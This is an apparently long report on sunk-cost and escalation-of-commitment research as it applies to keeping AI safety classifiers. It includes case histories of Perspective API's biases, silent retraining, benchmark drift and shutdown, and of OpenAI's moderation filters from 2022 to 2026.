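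This result is suggestive at best. The groups had about 18 people each, and price made no significant difference to attendance over the whole season. The difference in the first half was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Oddly, a $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Pooled results from many later studies do show that the effect fades with time when people decide whether to use something they have already bought. If safety tools are similar, attachment to a purchase should be strongest soon after it, and a filter still running five years later has probably been kept for another reason.

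In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, students held tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and a more enjoyable one for $50. Just over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when a different group was told they had won the choice of trips in a radio contest and paid nothing, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Arkes and Blumer meant this version to test whether personal involvement matters, but drew no firm conclusion. Perhaps some students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

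A recent replication suggests that a dislike of waste has a real but weak effect on decisions. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) gave 659 people three scenarios from a 1996 paper by Arkes. In one, a company has nearly finished developing a tent when a rival releases a better, cheaper one. The owner can finish the project or sell the material for $10,000, either as scrap or to a roofer who will use it. Although the price was the same, people were more likely to finish the tent if the material would otherwise be scrapped, and they rated avoiding waste as their main reason. The effect was less than half the original size (0.09 against 0.23 on a standard scale).

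Another scenario is more like replacing a filter. Last year's tax software is now worthless, and the owner must decide whether to buy the new version. In 1996, 11.5% of participants said they would buy it if the old program had no trade-in value, against 37.9% if they got a rebate for it, although both groups would pay the same net price. Zhu and Feldman found no such difference, but theirs was a poor test of the theory because participants' ratings of wastefulness did not differ between the two versions of the scenario as intended.

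### Does responsibility make people throw good money after bad?

The idea of escalation comes from an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, and others learned that a different officer had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice gave that division more money if it had failed than if it had succeeded.

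Dhanda and colleagues repeated this with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division chosen in the first round.

| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Division did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

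Dhanda and colleagues report partial support for Staw because people favoured a division they had chosen themselves. But people gave it less money after failure, the opposite of Staw's most striking result. Even those responsible for the first choice put well under half of the new money into a failing division, though on average they gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited the choice, a difference of about a fifth. A safety manager who behaved the same way would slightly favour a filter she had picked herself, but its failure would not lead her to spend more on it.

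Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did not find even this milder bias. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. They changed one part of Staw's procedure by not asking the participants responsible for the first choice to justify it in writing. Writing a justification might commit people more firmly, which would matter in companies, where someone usually has to write a case for buying a tool.

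Some earlier studies also reported negative or mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition in which Staw had found escalation, and their participants either cut the failing division's funding or split the money about evenly. Białek and colleagues list other mixed results, including a comparison in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. They also cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. This discrepancy is worrying because, according to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, most research on escalation uses imaginary scenarios and almost no experiments on personal responsibility have had real consequences.

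The broadest summary, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable. It combined the results of more than 160 studies from decades of research on what causes escalation, and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money and time are more likely to escalate. But it came before the replications by Białek and Dhanda, and pooling studies does not remove a flaw they share, such as failing to separate the effect of money spent from that of nearness to completion.

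### Basketball players and a failing hospital

Evidence from real organisations does not rely on imaginary money. Teams in the National Basketball Association take turns to pick new players, and an early pick is a costly investment. According to a summary on Globis Insights, a business school's website, Staw and Hoang (1995) found that teams gave their most expensive picks more time on court and kept them longer, even after allowing for performance, injuries and trades.

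Coaches may have had good reasons, though. A team's scouts might have seen promise in a player that his scoring record didn't yet show, or fans might have bought tickets to watch him. Camerer and Weber (1999) reanalysed the basketball data to account for such explanations and still found escalation, but it was weaker and shorter-lived. The same difficulty arises with a safety filter, because the engineers who run it know things about it that no published test captures. If they keep it despite poor scores, an outsider can't easily tell whether they are relying on that knowledge or are just attached to the filter.

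Organisations can also persist with bad practices for reasons that have little to do with past spending. Sleesman's *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* describes an English hospital that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patients' complaints, rising deaths and outside investigations. Its culture was so optimistic that staff concentrated on good news and dismissed evidence of mistakes. Sleesman also reports that managers often support a chief executive's failing strategy for fear of disagreeing openly. Either problem could keep a bad safety tool in place even after an organisation has written off the tool's original cost.

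The studies cited here deal with investments, products and personnel, and none concerns AI safety teams. Most of the participants were students or people recruited online. Applying the findings to the owners of a classifier is therefore a guess, though a more reliable one where the psychology does not depend on the type of project.

### Why people find it hard to stop

One explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate it with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game when a blizzard begins. One won his ticket and the other paid for his.

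To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in dollars, the ticket cost $9, sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $16, and the game is worth 4 points of enjoyment. Losing the ticket money alone causes 3 points of pain and the snow alone causes 4, but together they cause only 5, the square root of 25. The friend with the free ticket gets 4 − 4 = 0 from going and 0 from staying at home, so he doesn't mind which he does. The friend who paid gets 4 − 5 = −1 from going and −3 from staying, so he goes. Similarly, a manager who already feels the loss of $8 million on a disappointing filter may hardly notice another million spent trying to rescue it.

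Arkes and Blumer thought the deeper reason people continue failing projects was that stopping means admitting waste. Other people's opinions also matter, since overconfident people escalate more when they decide in public but not in private. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication in which a total of 2,754 US adults rated decision makers who either continued or stopped. After an earlier investment, those who continued were judged more competent, warm and confident. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. So a manager who drops an expensive filter may look worse to her colleagues even if she is right.

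Decision dilemma theory holds instead that people mostly continue failing projects because the evidence is unclear. In one experiment, participants who received ambiguous early results put in more money when things went badly, while those who received clear results did not. This may be the explanation that best fits safety tools, because a month without incidents is weak evidence that a filter works.

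### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Continuing with a troubled project is not always a mistake. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* points out that one has to know why people continued before calling their decision a sunk cost effect. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov apply this to company software projects, which are notorious for running late and over budget. They build separate models of rational and irrational escalation.

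The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it can be rational to take sunk costs into account, because past spending can carry information, continuing can protect a reputation, and people with limited means may be unable to start again. Each of these reasons could apply to a team that owns a safety classifier, but only in some circumstances.

A team has a good reason to keep an old classifier if it has learned things about it that it can't yet know about a new one. After two years of tuning, the team knows which attacks the classifier misses and which harmless questions it wrongly flags, whereas a replacement might have been through only a few laboratory tests. This reason weakens as the protected model gains new abilities, because experience with old attacks is then less useful for predicting new ones. The team may also be able to reuse some of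 its knowledge. If it can train the replacement on its collection of labelled attacks, what it spent building that collection is no reason to keep the old tool.

Reputation is harder to judge. A company that keeps dropping safeguards soon after announcing them will struggle to convince customers that the next one will last, so it may be right to keep an adequate classifier for a while. This reason mostly disappears if the company can explain that a replacement catches more attacks. Managers also have their own reputations to consider. If colleagues respect people who persist, as Umphres found, keeping a poor filter can be sensible for a manager's career even though it is bad for everyone the filter is supposed to protect. Telling her about the sunk cost fallacy won't help, since she isn't making that mistake.

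Limited resources matter most to small teams with fixed budgets. Suppose a team has $10 million for the year and has spent $8 million improving its classifier by September, when a better one appears that would cost $6 million to install. With $2 million left, the team can only afford to patch the old one. Once the new budget arrives in January, it needs another reason not to switch. A large AI company could probably find $6 million at any time of year, but it might be short of engineers or have a new model to launch within weeks.

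Waiting can also be reasonable when something better is on its way. Arkes and Blumer discuss an analysis by Northcraft and Wolf (1984) of a man at a bus stop who wonders whether to take a taxi. The longer he has waited, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so patience makes sense. A safety team could likewise keep its present classifier for three months because a much better replacement is due then. This argument works only if the date is believable, so it fails if the team has been postponing the replacement for two years.

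### What helps people stop

Most advice on escalation begins with having someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports that experiments have shown that removing personal responsibility reduces escalation. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones.

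More recent evidence is less encouraging. In the replication by Białek and colleagues, changing the decision maker made no difference. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on changes of responsibility as having mixed results. Newcomers can also inherit a commitment. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Olivola (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it.

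Arkes and Blumer's plane scenario gives a rough idea of how much an outside perspective might help. When students were told they were the company's president, 85% would finish the plane. When the company was described from the outside, 64% would. The drop is useful, but most people still wanted to finish. An independent reviewer of a safety classifier would probably be a little less attached to it than the team that built it, but could still give too much weight to the work already done.

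Making people answer for their decisions may not reduce escalation. Earlier research by Simonson and Staw suggested that people escalate less if others will judge how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed, even after they strengthened the accountability in a second experiment.

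Teaching people about sunk costs does not seem to help them much in ignoring those costs. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and the students' own professor handed it out in class. A third of them chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken an economics course. Meyer and Steyn presented a troubled project at five stages to 180 master's students in engineering management who had studied project management. Most chose to continue the project despite clear evidence against doing so.

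Sleesman recommends comparing the present course with a specific alternative instead of just asking whether to continue or quit. A safety team could do this by running a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic. However, seeing an alternative doesn't always persuade people to switch. In the printing company scenario, the owner could buy a faster press for $10,000, but nearly half of the students told they had just bought a press still refused it.

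Setting a standard in advance looks more useful for safety tools, because it makes unclear results easier to judge. In the experiment on ambiguous feedback, people who had a standard to judge the results against escalated less. Sleesman likewise advises setting specific goals before making a big investment. For example, a team could decide before launch to replace its classifier if it misses more than 5% of a fresh set of attacks in two successive quarters. The attacks have to be new each time, because a classifier can keep passing a test made of the attacks it was tuned on while missing the ones users are trying now.

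## Perspective API: a toxicity filter that became a standard, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API is a free online service that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate their comment sections. AI researchers then made it the usual way of checking whether a language model writes offensive text, and kept using it for years after its errors were public. Because the service was free, money already spent can't explain why they stayed with it. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

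### A short text in, a score out

According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, many news sites had closed their comment sections because sorting millions of comments took too much money and labour. Perspective does part of this sorting by giving each comment a website sends it a score from 0 to 1. The main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would probably make others leave the conversation. Other scores cover severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The classifier receives only the text, so a comment containing a swear word gets the same score whether it was written to a friend or a stranger.

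Each website decides what to do with the score. Coral, which makes commenting software for newsrooms, sets its cut-off at 0.8 by default. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests asking writers to reconsider at about 0.85 and sends the highest-scoring posts to a human moderator.

A score of 0.8 is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how common toxic comments are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose four out of five comments scoring 0.8 in that collection are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the odds for a comment scoring 0.8 drop to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. This is tolerable for a newspaper if a moderator reads whatever the tool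 flags, but it is a bigger problem for a researcher who counts every text above a cut-off as toxic.

### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The *New York Times* used it to sort comments for its moderators and opened about a third more articles to comments. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, said it had cut human moderation by 60%. These are customer testimonials in a press release, but they describe the job Jigsaw built the tool for.

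Perspective gained a second use when Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used it to measure how often language models produce toxic text. They had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for human readers. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations, and Perspective scores each of them. Even when the first half was harmless, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation about half the time.

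Gehman and two co-authors also rated 100 texts by people and 100 by GPT-2, an earlier model, themselves. Their ratings agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the human texts and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. With so few texts the gap could be chance, but nobody had designed the tool for machine-written text.

Others soon adopted the method. Google's researchers used it to grade one of their own models in *GLaM* (2021). Liang, Bommasani and colleagues built it into HELM, a public comparison of many companies' models, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective at Jigsaw, described it as the standard test for toxicity in language models and said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used it.

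Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and sorted them by purpose.

| What the researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluated language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtered training text | 29 |
| Criticised the tool itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (61 + 50 + 29) used Perspective as the measuring instrument, so any mistake it made affected their results. The counts are approximate because one author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that repeated the sorting as a check agreed on the purpose only 80% of the time.

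Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons for the tool's popularity. It appeared in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, when companies and researchers wanted automatic detectors. It was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Google's name made it credible, and Jigsaw published more about how it worked than most companies do. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM relied on Perspective, anyone who wanted comparable results had a reason to use it too.

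### How one tool came to mark its own work

Perspective came to be used at three stages of building a language model. In the first, labelling, researchers used its scores to sort text into toxic and non-toxic examples, and trained new classifiers and safer models on those labels.

Developers next used Perspective to filter training data, removing text it rated as toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These are far stricter than Coral's 0.8, and Welbl and colleagues noted that Jigsaw had designed its corrections for bias to work at higher scores.

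The last stage was grading, usually with RealToxicityPrompts, so the same tool could be used both to filter a model's training data and to score its output. Gehman and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained GPT-2 further on text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, then graded the result with Perspective. The chance of at least one toxic continuation after a harmless opening fell from 48% to 23%. Much of that is probably a real improvement, since Perspective's scores matched people's judgments most of the time. But some of it could come from the model learning to avoid text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic, and Perspective's own scores can't separate the two effects.

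An invented example shows how this process can hide an error. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive texts, but also flags 40% of harmless texts that mention gay people and 1% of other harmless texts. One developer uses it to filter the training text for model A, and another pays people to filter the text for model B. Model A's training text has lost 40% of the harmless writing about gay people, so the model tends to avoid the subject.

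Both models then answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gives 10 abusive answers. Model A mentions gay people harmlessly in 60 answers, and model B does so in 100. The developers grade both models with the original classifier.

| Answers the classifier flags | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless, mentioning gay people | 24 | 40 |
| Other harmless | 9 | 9 |
| Total out of 1,000 | 42 | 58 |

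Model A scores better than model B, at 4.2% toxic against 5.8%, although it is just as abusive and less able to discuss gay people. A developer who sees only the totals would conclude that the automatic filter worked better than the human one. The totals also hide the opposite error. If the classifier misses politely worded abuse, that abuse stays in the training text, and the classifier misses it again when the model repeats it.

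Exposing such errors requires a different measure. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making models less toxic and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a piece of text. One method, PPLM, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on text in African-American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. PPLM steers a model with a different toxicity classifier from Perspective as it writes, so the result shows that detoxifying a model can do this kind of damage, but doesn't measure how much Perspective caused.

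Vasserman gave the same warning about her own tool. She told Tech Brew that people harass some groups so often online that removing toxic text can also remove too much ordinary text about those groups, and a model may then be unable to talk about them.

### The classifier changed and the benchmark did not

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it, and users could not go back to an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023. Perspective had rated 21,744 of them as toxic in 2020, but rated 11,676 as toxic in 2023. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, though these two counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way.

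Many of the changes were clear improvements. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01 (*semen* is Indonesian for cement), and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several openings with inventive swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. Jigsaw had fixed a lot of mistakes, but the benchmark still carried the labels from 2020, so researchers who downloaded it got the old mistakes.

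This affected how safe models looked. Developers usually scored a model's new continuations with the current version of Perspective but kept the old labels for the openings. A model that continued the football sentence harmlessly got credit for staying polite after an opening labelled toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored openings and continuations with the same version, the models scored as more toxic than they did with mixed versions, especially after toxic openings.

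They also rescored the answers of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the share of answers that Perspective rated as toxic, 13 models' results changed and 24 models changed rank, since a model can move when others pass it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small drop could move it 12 places only because the models in that part of the table were almost level. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the rescoring would have mattered little to a buyer choosing from the top of the list.

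The effect on research was more serious. The designers of one method for reducing toxicity, published only months earlier, had compared it with scores copied from older papers. After rescoring, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with some older methods than its designers had reported. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring and rescore all outputs before comparing them. They also suggested that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model, to detect unannounced changes to the API.

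### Errors that everyone could read about

People had known about Perspective's weaknesses almost from the start. An early press report preserved in the AI Incident Database found that "This is awesome" scored 3% for toxicity and the same sentence with a swear word scored 98%, while harmful statements often passed if they were polite. In 2018 Jigsaw's own researchers reported that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Fortune (2019) reported that Perspective also rated tweets in African-American English as toxic, which Maarten Sap, one of the researchers behind that result, called "a pretty big problem".

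Later studies, which Hartmann and colleagues collect, found more:

- An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.
- German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.
- Replies that argued against hate speech scored as hateful themselves, and hatred expressed through hints went undetected.
- On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective did badly at finding what human readers had marked as uncivil. Its best result at any cut-off was 0.33 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. A detector would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and two thirds of those it flagged were fine.

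Jigsaw tried to fix these problems. It added training examples that used words such as "gay" and "Muslim" in harmless ways, published tests for this kind of bias, and ran a public competition on it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason Perspective's failures are so well documented, and that closed competitors could be worse. They also note that outsiders could measure the remaining bias but not explain it, because Jigsaw had not documented who rated the training comments.

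Researchers who kept using Perspective mostly knew about its faults. Sap co-wrote *RealToxicityPrompts* a year after his dialect study, and that paper has a section on the tool's bias against minorities. Liang and his co-authors explained that they chose Perspective for HELM because they preferred a detector with well-studied faults to "potentially better but largely unproven" ones. Yet *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* illustrates the scoring with an example in which a model completes a sentence about somebody's father with "son of an immigrant grocer", and Perspective's label is "toxic".

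Their reason is respectable, since a reader can allow for a known bias, but it has two weaknesses. A new detector can't build up a long record of testing until people use it, so the rule favours whichever tool came first. And because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without saying so, the version HELM used was not necessarily the one earlier studies had examined.

### The shutdown and the missing successor

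Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool".

Forums are mostly turning to general language models. Discourse has been moving its customers to workflows where a model judges each post, and its staff say this does everything Perspective did and adapts better to each community's rules. Some customers had switched before the announcement. One forum owner still relied on Perspective as his only toxicity tool because the cheap Google model he had tried wasn't good enough. A reply pointed out that this model was already several versions out of date. An outdated judgment of an alternative can keep people using a tool as effectively as money they have spent on it.

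Other sellers promise that customers will hardly notice the change. ExtraLenses' *The self-hosted Perspective API replacement* offers a copy of Perspective's interface, so that a website doesn't have to change its moderation code. Vettly's *Migrate from Perspective API* describes a service that keeps Perspective's categories but runs on OpenAI's moderation service. These are advertisements and don't prove the products' quality, but they suggest that Perspective's categories of abuse may remain in use after its classifier is gone.

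Researchers are in a harder position, because nobody can rescore old results once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which record how the tool behaved between May and August 2026. They also drew up ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Tie every result to a fixed version that others can cite |
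| Validity | State exactly what it measures, and where it stops working |
| Context | Take in who is speaking, about whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Test each language and report it separately |
| Independence | Be open-source, belong to no vendor, and stay separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and rating instructions to outsiders |
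| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the people it affects, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish regular independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding, so that no single funder can end it by leaving |

They conclude that no existing classifier meets both of the first two. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's loose definition of toxicity. OpenAI's service has a fixed list of categories, and the model behind its "latest" label can change at any time, as Perspective's did. Anyone can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep them unchanged. These models take their definition of harm from written instructions, so each user can define toxicity carefully, but the result depends on the wording, which users seldom record and number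 as they would software versions.

The reproducibility part of this problem looks solvable. A researcher could download one of these models, keep using the same version and publish her exact instructions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend much the same as a stopgap. Validity is harder, because somebody has to check in each language that the model's judgments under those instructions match those of the people it is supposed to represent, and repeat the work as slang changes. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the obstacle is a lack of money and recognition, since universities and conferences give little credit for maintaining a measuring tool.

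### Was Perspective locked in?

Perspective fits Arthur's model of competing technologies better than password rules or security products do. A researcher in 2022 with a new way of making models less toxic might find five earlier papers that report Perspective scores for their own methods. If she also uses Perspective, she can copy those scores into her table, although this practice turned out to be unsound. With another detector, she would have to obtain all five models' outputs and score them again. So she uses Perspective, and the next researcher has six papers to match. Each user makes the tool more attractive to the next, even though none of them has invested money in it.

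Because Perspective API was free, a rival could not undercut it without paying people to use its own service. This also blocked the market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis expected.

It is much less certain that a better tool was available. When Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a sample representing one day of Twitter, Perspective was very poor at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models. Tonneau also co-wrote *Bye Bye Perspective API*, so this evidence comes from a critic of the tool. Large language models are now the obvious substitute, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour them either. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania describes a test of several moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences, in which Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-4o took the most measured approach. The researchers had yet to compare the systems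 with human judgements, so the test doesn't show which were most accurate. People may therefore have kept Perspective for most of its life because they had no usable substitute.

Researchers could have used Perspective better by dating their scores, rescoring old outputs, having people check a sample, or running a second detector alongside it. Most of these steps would have taken little time or money. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring in 2023, and concern about bias in the scores was older. If researchers were slow to take these steps, neglect explains the delay at least as well as lock-in does, because nobody stood to gain from leaving scores undated.

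Hartmann and colleagues say their evidence for path dependence is qualitative, but their counts allow a rough check. Matching earlier scores matters a lot to someone ranking language models and much less to a social scientist studying one online argument, yet 50 of the papers are in social science. Price and convenience are enough to explain those 50, and could explain many of the 61 evaluations of language models too. A proper test would follow the papers year by year. If the need to match old scores kept researchers using Perspective, those starting on a new question, with no earlier scores to match, should have moved to newer detectors first.

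The harm is also hard to measure. On news sites Perspective seems to have done more good than damage, partly because people reviewed many of its decisions. In language models it helped with the crudest problem, and by 2023 Vasserman said that the debate was no longer about models producing racial slurs unprompted. The filters probably harmed people who write in African-American English or about being gay or Muslim, because they removed more of these people's harmless text, but nobody has measured how much better the models would have served them with another filter. *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, a post by the Slashdot user tedlistens, summarises a 2023 Fast Company article in which Vasserman said that her team at Jigsaw had to be "a little bit careful" about using Perspective to police AI, because they had built it for people talking to people. A former employee worried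 that it could only be a stopgap for AI safety.

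## OpenAI's content filters, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has given developers a free content filter since 2022, and at least one of the services now competing for Perspective's customers runs on it. Internally, OpenAI has since added filters that work from a written policy and has twice changed how it trains its models to respond to harmful requests. The free filter has improved too, but it still scores text against a fixed list of categories, and in June 2026 it was using a model from September 2024.

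### A classifier trained on labelled examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its 2022 filter, a small language model. The filter covered five kinds of harmful content (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors. People labelled texts using detailed instructions, and the model learned from these examples to score each text separately for each of the eight categories.

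OpenAI's main difficulty was finding enough harmful text to train the classifier. Fewer than one in a thousand of the real prompts it sampled involved self-harm. It therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores guide what people label next. The classifier scores a large batch of real traffic, and people label some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The team then retrains the classifier on the new labels and repeats the process. In one experiment, each round added about 2,000 labelled texts from a pool of 500,000. At the measured rates, 2,000 random texts would include about two examples of self-harm, while 2,000 chosen by active learning would include 37.

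Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, using a measure on which 1 means finding every harmful text with no false positives. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.91 and Perspective 0.88. On threats in Jigsaw's own test data, Perspective scored 0.75 and OpenAI's classifier 0.61, though the two tools defined threats only roughly the same way. Each tool tended to do best on text labelled according to its own definitions, so a company that changes its definitions loses some of its existing classifier's accuracy.

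The classifier had other faults that its makers knew about. An early version rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and adding 69,000 artificial examples reduced this bias without removing it. Only about 5% of the training text was in languages other than English. The classifier also covered only five kinds of harm, none of which included a request for help breaking into a company's payroll server.

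OpenAI opened the filter to developers in August 2022 as the Moderation endpoint, an online service that returns the filter's scores for a given text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) told developers in the launch announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, that it would save them from building and maintaining their own classifiers. At first, the endpoint was free only for text generated through OpenAI's own service.

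### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI trained its 2022 classifier on labelled examples, but not on the policy the labellers had followed. If OpenAI changed the policy, it had to get new examples labelled and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to avoid this problem. A policy expert writes the rules and labels a small set of examples. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, labels the same examples using the same rules, without access to the expert's labels. Where the labels differ, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasons, finds the ambiguous wording and rewrites it. They repeat this until the results are good enough. OpenAI said that this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. The estimate comes from the company selling the model, but the saving is easy to believe because nobody has to label thousands of texts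 or train anything.

The drawback was cost. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a call to a model of this size often costs a few cents, while large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a day. Even at one cent each, a billion decisions would cost $10 million. OpenAI suggested that developers with a lot of text could use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model, so the new method was partly a faster way to make the old kind of classifier.

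A year later, OpenAI did release another classifier with fixed categories. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation, which OpenAI built from GPT-4o. It could check images as well as text in six categories, and it added two categories for advice on committing crimes, which would probably cover the payroll request. On an internal test of 40 languages, it scored 42% higher than its predecessor, and its score for Telugu was 6.4 times as high. OpenAI also adjusted the classifier's output scores to reflect real probabilities more closely, so that developers would have less trouble choosing a cut-off than Perspective's users had.

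OpenAI stuck with fixed categories after showing that a model could apply any policy, probably because of cost rather than habit. It was giving the service away to every developer, and running something like GPT-4 on all that traffic would have been very expensive. A free filter probably had no usable alternative to fixed categories in 2024.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and the Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two cheaper models that can apply a written policy and that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers could use it to find content for which the Moderation endpoint has no category, such as posts about cheating on a video game forum or fake reviews on a shopping site.

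The models are public versions of an internal tool called the Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by giving it policies and texts and rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy, uses a lot of computing power to apply it carefully, and relaxes it as staff learn which risks are real. Changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. For Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, the tool checks the output step by step as the model produces it and blocks anything it judges unsafe.

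In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power, though the usual share could be far lower. Still, the peak figure shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for more than its old filters.

OpenAI reports mixed results on accuracy. In one test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The gpt-oss-safeguard models and the Safety Reasoner both beat the reasoning version of GPT-5 on this test, which surprised OpenAI because the public gpt-oss-safeguard models are so small. On ToxicChat, a public set of questions that users put to a chatbot, GPT-5 did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

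### Why the small classifiers stayed

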